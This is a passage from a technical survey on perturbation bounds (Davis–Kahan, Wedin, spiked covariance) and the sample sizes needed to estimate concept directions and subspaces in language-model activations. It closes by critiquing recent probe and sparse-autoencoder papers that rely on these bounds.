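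For the first direction the gap is 30 − 12 = 18. With ‖Z‖ in the numerator, the theorem bounds the sine by 6.57/(18 − 6.57) = 0.58, so the estimate is at most 35° from the truth. Including the printed √2 in the bound on the sine would give 54°. For the top two directions the gap is 8 and the bound is 6.57/1.43 = 4.6, which is uninformative because a sine cannot exceed 1. For all three directions the gap is 4, because A has no fourth singular value. This gap is smaller than the noise norm, so the theorem does not apply.

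Theorem 4 of Yu and colleagues, their bound for non-square matrices, is looser here because of its factor 2σ₁ + ‖Z‖. Even for the first direction, it gives an uninformative bound of 2 × (60 + 6.57) × 6.57/(900 − 144) = 1.16.

The 2014 preprint also uses a convention that fails for the full span of the rows. It sets the squared singular value after the last non-zero one to −∞, which makes the gap infinite and the bound zero however noisy the data are. For right singular vectors in a high-dimensional space, the proof requires 0 instead. With 0, the bound for all three directions in the example is about 92, while the distance cannot exceed √3.

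### The typical angle

For random noise, we can calculate the typical angle directly. Summing the rows of Â with the true weights uᵢ gives σᵢvᵢ plus a noise vector uᵢᵀZ. Because uᵢ has length one and the rows have independent noise, each of the p entries of the noise vector has variance 1/n, where n is the number of pairs behind each row. Its squared length is therefore close to p/n, which is 41 in the example.

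The noise vector is almost orthogonal to vᵢ, since its component along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Signal and noise thus form the two short sides of a right triangle, and the estimated direction lies along the hypotenuse. With s for the singular value,

```
  cos² θ  =  s² / ( s² + p/n )        or        tan θ  =  √(p/n) / s
```

The angles are 12° for s = 30, 28° for s = 12 and 58° for s = 4.

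This calculation uses the true weights, while the singular value decomposition estimates them from Â. The estimated weights are the eigenvectors of the 3 × 3 matrix ÂÂᵀ, which is approximately AAᵀ plus 41 times the identity matrix. Adding a multiple of the identity doesn't change the eigenvectors, and the remaining random errors rotate the weights by less than 1° in a typical sample. The decomposition therefore recovers the weights of the third pair almost exactly, although the estimated activation direction for that pair is 58° off.

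In this formula, the angle depends only on the product n·s², so estimating the weak third direction as accurately as the first would take 100 × (30/4)² = 5,625 pairs per row.

Subtracting the common centre from the class means leaves the formula unchanged if the classes have equally many prompts. Four centred class means have at most three non-zero singular values and behave like the three contrasts here. Unequal sample sizes cause more trouble. If one contrast had only 25 pairs, noise would add 164 to its squared length instead of 41. That exceeds the squared signal of the second direction, 144, so the decomposition could return noise from that contrast as a concept direction.

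### Why Wedin's bound is looser

Wedin's theorem, like the Davis–Kahan theorem, has to cover the worst noise of a given size. Consider noise that subtracts 4.1 from the second singular value and adds 4.1 to the third, without changing any singular vector. The values 12 and 4 become 7.9 and 8.1, so the second and third directions swap order, and the estimated top two directions include one that is orthogonal to the true plane. This noise has norm 4.1, so any bound that holds for all noise of norm up to 6.57 must allow an angle of 90°. Random noise of norm 6.57 spreads over all 4,096 coordinates, and its component along the second pair of singular vectors has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

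Subtracting ‖Z‖ from the gap accounts for much of the difference. Cai and Zhang (2016), in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics*, quote Wedin's theorem in a form that avoids this subtraction. Its denominator is σ̂ₖ − σₖ₊₁, a sample singular value minus a population one. Random noise adds about 41 to each squared singular value, so the sample singular values are typically 30.7, 13.6 and 7.5. This makes the denominators larger than the population gaps.

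| Directions kept | Typical largest angle | Bound using σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖Z‖ | Bound using σ̂ₖ − σₖ₊₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 12° | 35° | 21° |
| first two | 28° | none | 43° |
| all three | 58° | none | 61° |

The two forms do not contradict each other. In the worst case, the sample values would shrink instead of growing, and the second form would also become uninformative.

When all three directions are kept, the second form needs no unknown singular value, because σ₄ is zero, and its proof is short. Any unit vector in the estimated subspace is a weighted sum of the rows of Â, with a weight vector of length at most 1/σ̂₃. The part of the vector outside the true subspace comes only from the rows of Z, so its length is at most ‖Z‖/σ̂₃. A researcher who keeps the full span of the class-mean contrasts can compute this ratio from σ̂₃ and an estimate of the noise norm ‖Z‖.

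### Activation directions are harder to estimate than weights

Wedin's theorem gives one bound for both sides, although in the example the weights are accurate to within a degree and the activation directions are not. Solving the two inequalities from the proof separately, without replacing both sines with the larger one, gives different bounds:

```
  sin θ_V  ≤  ( σₖ·‖ZᵀU‖ + σ̂ₖ₊₁·‖ZV‖ ) / ( σₖ² − σ̂ₖ₊₁² )
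  sin θ_U  ≤  ( σₖ·‖ZV‖ + σ̂ₖ₊₁·‖ZᵀU‖ ) / ( σₖ² − σ̂ₖ₊₁² )
```

Cai and Zhang prove bounds of this kind and show that they are the best possible up to a constant factor. In the example, ‖ZᵀU‖ is about 6.4 for the first direction because it measures noise in 4,096 coordinates, and ‖ZV‖ is about 0.17 because it measures noise in three. The bounds are then 16° for the activation direction and 7° for the weights.

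For random noise with variance 1 in every entry, they also derive the rate at which each error shrinks. If A has rank k, the expected squared sine of the largest angle is, up to a constant, at most

```
  activation directions (right):   p·(σₖ² + m) / σₖ⁴
  weights (left):                  m·(σₖ² + p) / σₖ⁴
```

When σₖ² is much larger than p, these expressions are roughly p/σₖ² and m/σₖ². The first is larger because a direction in activation space has p coordinates, each with its own noise, while a list of weights has only m. In the units of these formulas, the example's singular values are ten times larger, so the weakest is 40. For a three-row matrix with a single direction of that strength, the expression is 2.6 for the activation direction, which is uninformative, and 0.007 for the weights.

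Between these extremes, when σₖ² is far above √(mp) but far below p, the weights can be recovered, but Cai and Zhang show that no method can reliably recover the activation directions. Their proof requires at least 16 rows for each direction kept, so it does not formally cover the three-row example.

The same paper considers n activations from two unlabelled classes with means μ and −μ and unit noise, where p is at least n. Splitting the activations by their sign on the leading component works once the length of μ exceeds a constant times (p/n)^¼. Below a smaller multiple of (p/n)^¼, no method does much better than guessing. Estimating the direction of μ accurately requires a length well above √(p/n). With p = 4,096 and n = 100, (p/n)^¼ is about 2.5 and √(p/n) is 6.4. Two classes can therefore separate visibly in a PCA plot even when the estimated direction between them is mostly noise.

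### Bounds for random noise

Several recent results use the randomness of the noise to weaken the dependence on the gap. According to *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025), Vu and coauthors used the fact that the worst interactions between noise and signal are improbable when A has low rank. This effectively replaces the noise-to-gap ratio with a noise-to-signal ratio, which is often much smaller.

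Wang (2024), in *Analysis of Singular Subspaces Under Random Perturbations*, proves a result of this type for a fixed matrix A of rank r and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ in every entry. With high probability, and up to a constant factor,

```
  sin θ  ≲  τ·√k·√( r + log(m + p) ) / ( σₖ − σₖ₊₁ )  +  ‖Z‖ / σₖ
```

The first term covers mixing among the true directions and disappears when k = r. The second covers leakage into the rest of the space and does not depend on the gap. The result requires a gap of at least about τ·r·√(r + log(m + p)), which is 1.0 in the example. Wedin's theorem, as Chen and colleagues state it, requires a gap above 6.57.

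Wang's bound improves on Wedin's most clearly when two singular values are close. Suppose the second singular value were 28 instead of 12, leaving a gap of 2. Wedin's theorem then gives no guarantee for the first direction, while the two terms in Wang's bound are 0.17 and 0.22. In a typical sample, noise mixes the first two directions by only about 2°, and the first estimate is still about 12° from the truth.

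*SuperPCA* (2026) handles close singular values differently, by estimating a subspace with more dimensions than the target. If the question is only whether the first true direction lies in the span of the top two estimated directions, the relevant gap is between the first and third singular values, which in this example is 26 instead of 2.

The noise-to-signal ratio cannot be removed from the bound. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) cites a result on symmetric matrices with Gaussian noise. Under some assumptions, the estimated top eigenvector is completely random when the norm of the noise is at least as large as the top eigenvalue. The estimate can be better than random for a matrix with three rows and 4,096 columns. The matrix's third singular value, 4, is below the noise norm, but the estimated direction still has a cosine of 0.53 with the true one, compared with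 about 0.016 for a random direction.

The constants limit the practical use of these bounds. Wang gives a version with explicit constants, chosen for convenience and not optimized. Its conditions would require singular values about 150,000 times the noise standard deviation, but the largest in the example is 300 times.

Another of Wang's theorems has small constants and allows noise of any structure, including correlated noise. It needs only limits on ‖Z‖ and on ‖UᵀZV‖, the part of the noise that acts within the true subspaces. In the original example, it bounds the error in the first direction at 53°, compared with 35° from Wedin's theorem, and gives no useful bound for the first two directions. The random-noise results are therefore more useful for showing how the error scales than for guaranteeing the accuracy of a particular estimate.

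The low-rank assumption holds automatically for a few class means, because a matrix with three rows has at most three non-zero singular values. It is harder to justify for a matrix that stacks hundreds of individual contrast vectors. PCA on such a matrix measures the variation between prompts, which may span many more than the k directions of the concept subspace.

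## How much sampling noise to expect in high-dimensional activations

The Davis–Kahan and Wedin bounds divide the size of the error by a gap. To plan a study, a researcher also needs to know how large that error will be for a given number of prompts. In activation data it is often large, because thousands of coordinates each contribute some noise and there may be only a few hundred contrast pairs.

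### One difference-of-means direction

Let μ be the true mean contrast vector and S its squared length. Let T be the total variance of a contrast vector, which is the sum of the variances of its p coordinates. The average of n independent contrast vectors is d̄ = μ + e, where the sampling noise e has an expected squared length of x = T/n. As in the example with three contrasts, signal and noise are almost orthogonal, so the squared length of d̄ is about S + x. This gives

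```
  cos θ  ≈  √( S / (S + x) ) ,      x = T/n
```

The formula requires only independent pairs and finite variance spread across many directions, so the data need not be Gaussian. If the contrast vectors varied mainly along μ, e would not be orthogonal to μ.

Suppose p is 4,096, every coordinate of a contrast vector has variance 1, and S is 16. With 256 pairs, x is also 16 and the cosine is 0.71, an angle of 45°. The noise in any one coordinate has a standard deviation of only 1/16, but over 4,096 coordinates it adds up to a length of 4, the same length as the true mean contrast. With 1,024 pairs, x falls to 4 and the angle to 27°.

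Solving for n gives the number of pairs that a target squared cosine q requires:

```
  n  =  (T/S) · q / (1 − q)
```

In the example T/S is 256, so a squared cosine of 0.5 takes 256 pairs, 0.9 takes about 2,300 and 0.99 takes about 25,000.

A researcher can estimate x by dividing the total sample variance by n. The squared length of d̄ overestimates S by x on average, so the estimate of S is ‖d̄‖² − x, and the estimated cosine is √(1 − x/‖d̄‖²). In the example with 256 pairs, ‖d̄‖² is about 32, and using 32 as the estimate of S would give a cosine of 0.82 instead of 0.71. If the two prompts in each pair did not differ in the concept at all, d̄ would still have a length of about 4, and after scaling to length one it would look like any other concept direction.

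For two groups of unpaired prompts, x is the sum of the groups' total variances, each divided by that group's size. With equal variances, splitting 1,000 prompts into 900 and 100 gives 2.8 times as much noise as splitting them evenly. Unpaired groups also have a larger total variance, because there is no pairwise subtraction to cancel each prompt's topic.

### Effective rank and the size of E

Principal components come from the covariance matrix, so their accuracy depends on the error matrix E. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, determined the average operator norm of E for independent Gaussian data, up to a constant factor that they do not specify:

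```
  average ‖E‖  ≈  λ₁ · max( √(r/n) , r/n ) ,      r = T/λ₁
```

The effective rank r is the total variance T divided by the largest eigenvalue. It equals p when all directions have the same variance, and it is close to 1 when one direction has nearly all of it. (Their main definition replaces T with the square of the average length of a data vector, which changes r by at most a constant factor for Gaussian data.) An older bound uses p instead of r, which is sharp when all variances are equal but too large when a few directions have most of the variance.

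Suppose a population has p = 4,096 and three concept directions with variances 21, 7 and 4. The other 4,093 directions have variance 1, which is the noise level. The total variance is 4,125, so the effective rank is 4,125/21, or about 196. With 256 pairs, the formula gives ‖E‖ ≈ 18, leaving out the constant. This is larger than the population's largest eigengap, which is 14.

The bound sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/g excludes nothing until ‖E‖ is below half the eigengap g. When n is larger than r, this requires

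```
  n  >  4 · r · (λ₁/g)²
```

again leaving out the constant. Keeping only the first direction (g = 14) requires about 1,800 pairs. Keeping all three (g = 3) requires about 38,500.

A better constant would not reduce the second figure much. In a finite sample, the first direction v₁ is correlated by chance with every other direction. Its sample covariance with a direction of variance λⱼ has an expected square of λ₁λⱼ/n, so the vector of all these covariances has a length of about √(λ₁(T − λ₁)/n). In the example, this length falls below 1.5, half the eigengap, only after about 38,300 pairs. Koltchinskii and Lounici use a similar calculation to prove that ‖E‖ cannot be much smaller than their formula.

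Even without the three strong directions, and with variance 1 in all 4,096 directions, ‖E‖ would be about p/n + 2√(p/n). That is 24 for 256 pairs and 8 for 1,024, both too large for the bound to be informative for any choice of k. Getting this noise term alone below 1.5 would take about 12,100 pairs.

Replacing the sample with another of the same size does not help, because ‖E‖ varies little between samples. Koltchinskii and Lounici show that when r is below n, ‖E‖ stays within a constant times λ₁√(t/n) of its average with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ, for t between 1 and n. In the example, with 256 pairs and t = 3 (95% probability), λ₁√(t/n) is 2.3, while the average ‖E‖ is about 18.

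Real activations may have a much lower effective rank than this example. In the Qwen2.5-7B layer that Punglia and colleagues studied, the top ten directions captured 47.9% of the variation, so the largest eigenvalue was at least 4.79% of the total and the effective rank of the sample was at most 21. With r = 21, an eigengap of λ₁/2 requires about 340 independent samples, but an eigengap of λ₁/20 requires about 34,000. When the effective rank is low, the leading directions can therefore be estimated from relatively few samples, but trailing directions still need many.

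### The spiked covariance model

These sample sizes guarantee that even the worst error of a given size leaves some information about the subspace. The typical error is smaller, and the spiked covariance model gives a formula for it. In this model, which Johnstone proposed, all but a few eigenvalues of Σ are equal. The running example has this form. Rescale the data so that the common eigenvalue is 1, and let s be the amount by which the variance of a concept direction exceeds 1. Write γ for the ratio p/n, since g already stands for the eigengap. When p and n are both large, the squared cosine between the true direction and its estimate is

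```
  cos² θ  =  (1 − γ/s²) / (1 + γ/s)      if s > √γ
  cos² θ  =  0                           otherwise
```

Below the threshold s = √γ, the estimate carries no information about the true direction.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2008), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the noise only if some population eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √γ. Their proof covers complex Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions, and they conjectured the same threshold for real data. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, established the limits of the sample eigenvalues for any ratio of p to n, without assuming Gaussian data. Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance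 Model*, described the phase transition of the eigenvectors for Gaussian data. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, used elementary linear algebra to derive the squared cosine between the sample and population eigenvectors for one direction, and noted that a similar but more complicated analysis covers several directions.

For the running example, the formula gives these squared cosines. The last column is the overlap between the true and estimated three-dimensional subspaces, which is the average of the other three columns.

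| Pairs | Threshold √γ | s = 20 | s = 6 | s = 3 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 16,384 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With 256 pairs, the first estimated direction is 43° from the true one, the second is 67° away, and the third is pure noise. At 1,024 pairs, the first direction is within 25° of the truth, although the Davis–Kahan bound still guarantees nothing. The noise term alone would first allow an informative bound for the third direction at 12,100 pairs, when the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is already 0.87.

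The simulation by Yu and colleagues with the ordinary sample covariance tests the formula. There γ is 0.2 and s is 1 for each of the ten strong directions, so the formula gives each a squared cosine of 0.67. The predicted sin-theta distance in Frobenius norm is √(10 × 0.33), or 1.83, close to their observed median of 1.80.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of pairs for a target squared cosine q:

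```
  n  =  p · (1 + q·s) / ( (1 − q) · s² )
```

| Strength s | Pairs to reach the threshold | Pairs for q = 0.5 | Pairs for q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 230 | 1,950 |
| 6 | 114 | 910 | 7,300 |
| 3 | 455 | 2,300 | 16,800 |

The first entry is only a rough guide because the formula assumes that n is large. For strong directions, the required number of pairs is roughly proportional to 1/s. Near the threshold it is proportional to 1/s², so halving the strength of a weak direction can quadruple the number of pairs required.

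### Why principal components have a threshold

The difference-of-means direction has no threshold. Its squared cosine S/(S + x) decreases smoothly as the signal weakens. The formula for principal components contains the same expression as one of two factors:

```
  cos² θ  =  s/(s + γ)  ×  (1 − γ/s²)
```

In the spiked model, each contrast vector contains the concept direction multiplied by a score, which varies between pairs and can be positive or negative. Averaging the contrast vectors with known scores as weights would recover the direction with a squared cosine of s/(s + γ), by the same calculation as for the mean, with S = s and x = γ. PCA has to estimate the scores from the same noisy data, and the second factor in its squared cosine accounts for the resulting loss of accuracy. For the second direction at 256 pairs, the factors are 0.27 and 0.56. For a strength of 3, known scores would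 give a squared cosine of 0.16, and PCA gives 0.

Cai and Zhang's result on two unlabelled classes with means μ and −μ requires the length of μ to exceed a constant times (p/n)^¼. The two means give variance ‖μ‖² along μ, so this condition matches the threshold s > √γ up to a constant.

Nadler explains the loss of the direction as a crossover between two eigenvalues, one from the concept direction and the other the largest that noise produces. As the signal weakens, the noise eigenvalue exceeds the signal eigenvalue, and the leading eigenvector then points in a random direction. With finite p and n, this doesn't happen at a fixed ratio, but in any one dataset the estimate can lose the true direction abruptly as the noise grows.

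According to *A Guide for Sparse PCA*, Johnstone and Lu showed that the leading sample eigenvector converges to the true one only if p/n, the ratio of dimensions to samples, tends to zero. A set of prompts large enough for a small model may therefore be too small for a model with a larger hidden size, if the concept directions are equally strong in both.

### Inflated sample eigenvalues

Researchers often choose k from a scree plot, which shows the sample eigenvalues in descending order, and look for a gap. With few pairs, this plot can be badly misleading because the sample eigenvalues are too large. In the spiked model, their limits are

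```
  concept direction with s > √γ :   (1 + s)(1 + γ/s)
  largest noise eigenvalue      :   (1 + √γ)²
```

The second limit is the noise edge. A concept direction below the threshold produces no eigenvalue beyond it.

| Direction | True variance | Sample eigenvalue, 256 pairs | Sample eigenvalue, 1,024 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 21 | 37.8 | 25.2 |
| second | 7 | 25.7 | 11.7 |
| third | 4 | at most 25 | 9.3 |
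| largest noise eigenvalue | 1 | 25 | 9 |

With 256 pairs, at most 256 sample eigenvalues can be non-zero. Together they account for the total variance of about 4,125, which the population spreads across 4,096 directions, so they average about 16. Even if every direction had a true variance of 1, the plotted eigenvalues would fall from 25 to 9.

To a first approximation, each direction with a smaller variance λⱼ inflates the sample eigenvalue of a direction with variance λ by λλⱼ/(n(λ − λⱼ)), according to a formula that Lawley published in 1956 and Nadler connects to the spiked model. For the first direction in the example, one noise direction adds 0.004, but 4,093 of them add 16.8. The inflation is larger for directions with variance close to the noise level, so it also narrows the gaps between sample eigenvalues.

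The second and third population eigenvalues differ by 3, but at 256 pairs the gap in the plot is about 0.7. The third population eigenvalue is also 3 above the noise, and that gap disappears in the plot. The second sample eigenvalue has a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so in many samples it would be hard to distinguish from the noise edge. A researcher would probably keep one direction, although the population has three.

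Treating the sample eigenvalues as true variances also exaggerates the accuracy of the estimated directions. The second direction has a sample eigenvalue of 25.7 but a squared cosine of 0.15, whereas a direction with a true variance of 25.7 would have a squared cosine of 0.59 at 256 pairs.

It is possible to undo the inflation by solving the first formula for s. With b = λ̂ − 1 − γ, the solution is

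```
  s  =  ( b + √(b² − 4γ) ) / 2
```

An eigenvalue of 37.8 then gives s = 20, and the squared cosine follows. The correction is imprecise near the noise edge. Eigenvalues of 25.2 and 26.1, both within one standard deviation of 25.7, give strengths of 5.0 and 6.7 and squared cosines of 0.09 and 0.19. The correction also assumes a noise variance of 1. If the variance differs, the researcher can first divide the eigenvalues by an estimate of it, such as the average sample variance per direction outside the leading components. *Asymptotics of empirical eigenstructure for high dimensional spiked covariance* (Wang and Fan, 2017) proposes a covariance estimator that corrects these biases in a more general setting.

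The limits are fairly accurate at realistic sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 1,000 samples with 2,000 coordinates and two directions with variances 4 and 3, for which their theory predicts sample eigenvalues of 6.67 and 6. They observed 6.40 and 5.85 with Gaussian data, and 6.73 and 6.01 with data built from values of −1 and 1. The paper's formula gives a noise edge of 5.83, only slightly below the second eigenvalue, but the paper prints the edge as 3.41, which makes the separation look much larger.

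### Noise that differs between directions

Real contrast vectors are unlikely to have the same variance in every direction outside the concept subspace. Nadler extends the eigenvalue formula to this case. A concept direction with total variance α has a sample eigenvalue of

```
  α · ( 1 + γ · average of ρ/(α − ρ) )
```

where the average runs over the noise variances ρ. The threshold is the value of α at which this expression stops decreasing and begins to rise, and the noise edge is its value at that point.

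Suppose that a tenth of the noise directions have variance 5.5 and the rest have variance 0.5, so the average is still 1. At 256 pairs, the threshold for α rises from 5 to about 12.5, and the noise edge rises from 25 to about 36. The second concept direction, with variance 7, is now undetectable. The first has a sample eigenvalue of about 40, much closer to the edge than before. If we assumed equal noise, we would compare this 40 with an edge of 25 and conclude that the direction is easy to estimate.

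The spectrum that Punglia and colleagues measured looks more like this case than like three spikes above a flat floor. The ninety directions after the top ten captured a further 26% of the variation. A spectrum that declines gradually has no clear boundary between concept directions and noise, so the running example is best treated as an order-of-magnitude guide.

### Heavy tails

Koltchinskii and Lounici's formula bounds ‖E‖ from above only when the tails of the data are about as light as a Gaussian's in every direction. For data with heavier tails, they quote a weaker bound that grows with the largest squared length among the n samples. Baik and Silverstein's theorem requires a finite fourth moment and describes the limit of large n. A few hundred contrast vectors may include one much longer than the rest, for example because a prompt has unusual formatting.

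Principal components are sensitive to a single unusually long vector. In the running example, the typical squared length of a contrast vector is about 4,125. If one of the 256 vectors is twice as long as the others, its squared length is 16,500, and it alone contributes 16,500/256 ≈ 64 to the sample variance along its own direction. This is well above the variance of 37.8 along the first concept direction, so the first principal component points mostly along that one contrast vector.

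The average is much less sensitive to a single long vector. The same vector adds 16,500/256² ≈ 0.25 to the squared length of the noise in d̄, which totals about 16. A single vector would have to be 16 times as long as the others to double that total.

Scaling every contrast vector to length one before PCA, as in the second estimator of Punglia and colleagues, limits the influence of any one prompt. It also changes the population covariance, so the principal components of scaled and unscaled vectors can differ even with unlimited data.

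### Correlated prompts

All the formulas so far count independent pairs. Many datasets combine a small number of templates with a larger number of topics, and two pairs built from the same template share part of their deviation from the mean. If each template occurs in m pairs, and ρ is now the share of the total variance that pairs with the same template have in common, the noise in the average becomes

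```
  x  =  (T/n) · ( 1 + (m − 1)·ρ )
```

Suppose 256 pairs come from 32 templates with eight pairs each, and ρ is 0.3. The factor in brackets is 3.1, so the average over the 256 pairs is only as accurate as an average over 83 independent pairs. With T = 4,096 and S = 16, as in the first example, x rises from 16 to 50 and the cosine falls from 0.71 to 0.49. The same happens when a researcher takes several tokens from each prompt and counts each token as a separate sample.

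Correlation also distorts the principal components. The part that eight pairs share through their template has an expected squared length of 0.3 × 4,096 ≈ 1,230. It adds 8 × 1,230/256 ≈ 38 to the sample variance along its own direction. There are 32 such directions, one per template, and the sample variance along each is at least as large as along the first concept direction, whose eigenvalue would be 37.8 with independent pairs. The leading components can then reflect the wording of the templates instead of the concept.

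Adding more pairs from the same templates does not solve this problem. As the number of pairs per template grows, x approaches 38.4, which is ρT divided by the number of templates, so the cosine for the difference-of-means direction cannot rise above 0.54. Writing 320 templates with eight pairs each would raise the cosine to 0.87.

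## Perturbation bounds applied to neural network representations

Interpretability researchers have begun to cite these theorems as evidence that a direction or subspace found in a network is reliable. Two papers build on the Davis–Kahan theorem, one for probes and one for sparse autoencoders, and a third uses Wedin's theorem to follow a concept direction through a model's layers. The proofs in all three papers concern idealized data, and their experiments on language models barely measure sampling error.

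### A stability rule for probes

A linear probe predicts a concept from the sign of a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. Its accuracy can vary sharply between runs and datasets, so Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a check to run before trusting a probe. The check averages hhᵀ over the activations h and uses the span of the resulting matrix's top k eigenvectors as the probe's subspace. Under Huang's Spectral Identifiability Principle, the probe is stable if the estimation error ‖E‖ of this matrix is below its eigengap g.

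The supporting theorem has two main parts. The first is the subspace bound sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/g. The second bounds how often a probe in the estimated subspace disagrees with the best linear probe in the true one, assuming that few activations lie near the decision boundary and that none has norm greater than B.

The subspace bound is false as printed because it lacks the factor of 2 needed when a bound uses only the population eigengap. If the true eigenvalues are 3 and 2, an error of norm just under 0.5 can turn the top eigenvector by nearly 45°, whose sine is 0.71, while the printed bound is 0.5. An error that lowers the 3 to 2.49 and raises the 2 to 2.51 has norm 0.51 and swaps the two eigenvectors. This case counts as stable under the rule, because 0.51 is below the eigengap of 1, although the estimated direction is orthogonal to the true one. The safe threshold is half the eigengap, which Huang's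 sample-size calculation uses. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) prints the same inequality without the 2. It uses the inequality to justify comparing whole top-k subspaces instead of single eigenvectors, and that advice still holds after the correction.

A more serious problem is that the matrix does not depend on the labels. A set of activations has the same average hhᵀ whether the labels record sentiment or language, so the "task" subspace is the same for both. Contrary to Huang's argument, a covariance matrix would keep the label-related structure. If two equally common classes have means m + μ and m − μ, the covariance already contains the between-class term μμᵀ, and skipping the centring adds only mmᵀ, which comes from the overall mean.

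A long shared mean can therefore pass the test by itself. If a mean of squared length 1,000 is added to the running example, whose strongest direction has variance 21, the eigengap for k = 1 is about 980 and the error with 256 samples is below 150. The direction counts as stable under the rule, but it would be the same for every concept. There is also little reason to expect concepts among the leading eigenvectors. In *Concepts Whisper* (2026), difference-of-means vectors tended to lie away from the top of the activation spectrum in 17 models. In 13 of them, the vectors lay further into the tail than a matched random baseline.

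### Where the dimension enters

Huang gives the required sample size as n ≳ log p / g², where ≳ leaves out a constant. This makes the hidden size p look almost irrelevant. For the top three directions of the running example, where g is 3, the expression equals 0.9, which is less than one sample. The expression also depends on the units of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten multiplies the eigengap by 100 and divides the requirement by 10,000, although the estimation problem is unchanged.

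The dimension is in the omitted constant. For a 95% guarantee, the proof in the appendix requires

```
  n  ≥  32 · v · log(40p) / g²
```

where v is the operator norm of the variance of hhᵀ. For Gaussian activations, v is about λ₁T, the largest eigenvalue times the total variance, and T usually grows in proportion to p. In the running example v is about 87,000, and the formula asks for 3.7 million samples. That is about a hundred times the 38,500 that the effective-rank estimate gave for the same three directions.

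The bound on disagreement has the same hidden dependence, through B. A typical activation in the running example has length 64, while scores along the strongest direction have a standard deviation of 4.6. The proof allows the whole activation to lie in the direction of the rotation, so with B = 64 and a rotation of 1.7°, the bound permits disagreement on up to two thirds of the activations. The proof also requires the estimated basis to be aligned with the true one, because eigenvectors have arbitrary signs and flipping them all would reverse every prediction of a probe with fixed weights. Refitting the weights in the estimated subspace avoids this.

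### The simulations

Huang tested the principle on simulated Gaussian data and Student-t data, which have heavier tails, using 100 to 1,000 samples. Every subspace error was below ‖E‖/g. This doesn't show that the printed inequality is correct, because random sampling rarely produces the worst-case E for a given norm. The probe's risk changed sharply near 500 samples, where the error approached the eigengap. That sample size depends on the simulated eigengap and covariance, so it is not a rule of thumb for activations.

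Clipping extreme values reduced the error for the Student-t data but made no difference for the Gaussian data. The best clipping quantile lay between 0.51 and 0.53 across 100 random seeds. Huang's guide for real networks covers only quantiles from 0.80 to 0.98, so a search that follows it would miss the optimum from the simulations.

The guide estimates ‖E‖ by splitting the data in two, computing the matrix from each half and taking half the operator norm of the difference. This is sensible for independent samples, because half the difference has the same covariance as the full-sample error. Huang did not run the guide on a network and leaves real representations to future work. With a few hundred samples, the guide's test would often fail even where the leading direction is partly right. In the running example, the test fails with 256 samples even for k = 1, although the first estimated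 direction has a squared cosine of 0.53 with the true one. Huang describes the condition as sufficient but not necessary.

### Sample sizes for subspace features

A sparse autoencoder expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. For example, the months of the year form a ring in the activations of Mistral-7B, and a standard autoencoder spreads that ring over many dictionary entries. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) replaces single directions with groups that activate together, so that one group can represent a whole subspace.

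They then ask how many activations it takes to estimate such a subspace. Their theorem assumes independent activations spread uniformly over a sphere of radius t inside a k-dimensional subspace, with no noise and no other concept present. The estimate is the span of the top k eigenvectors of the average hhᵀ. With 95% probability, every point of the sphere lies within ε of the estimated subspace if

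```
  n  ≥  128 · k² · log(40p) · (t/ε)²
```

The proof is a short application of Davis–Kahan. The population matrix has eigenvalue t²/k inside the subspace and 0 outside, so the eigengap is t²/k. A concentration inequality bounds ‖E‖, and the version of the theorem with a factor of 2 converts this into a bound on the angle between the estimated and true subspaces. Dalili and Mahdavi copy the reversed infinities from the published version of Yu and colleagues' theorem, but their proof uses the correct gap.

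Under these assumptions, however, k samples are enough. Random points on the sphere are linearly independent with probability one, so k of them span the subspace and the estimate is exact. For a ring in a plane (k = 2), with p = 4,096 and ε a tenth of the radius, the theorem requires about 615,000 samples, although two are enough. The bound is this loose because ‖E‖ includes errors in the variances within the subspace, which cannot rotate it. Without noise, the coupling to directions outside the subspace is exactly zero.

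The theorem is meant for comparing a subspace with a dictionary that covers the same feature with many single directions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that n must be at least (N − 1)·log(19N) for each of N directions to receive at least one sample with 95% probability. N grows exponentially with k, whereas the sample size in their theorem grows as k². For the ring, 16 directions are enough to bring every point within ε, which gives 86 samples, compared with 615,000 from the theorem. By these formulas the split dictionary needs fewer samples until about six dimensions, where the order reverses. A subspace still takes fewer samples in this model, but that follows from the count of k samples, not from the theorem.

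The count of k samples no longer applies when there is noise. Suppose every coordinate has noise of variance 1 and the ring adds a variance of 6 along each of its two directions. The spiked covariance formula then gives about 7,300 samples to reach a squared cosine of 0.9. The theorem has no noise term, so its sample count is the same for strong and weak features.

Real activations do not lie exactly inside small subspaces. When Dalili and Mahdavi applied PCA to GPT-2 activations, they needed 14 components to capture 90% of the variance for prompts with temporal terms and 33 for prompts with geographical terms. In a separate test, they sorted activations into 256 clusters and fitted 16 local components to each. These local subspaces captured 84% of the variance in new data.

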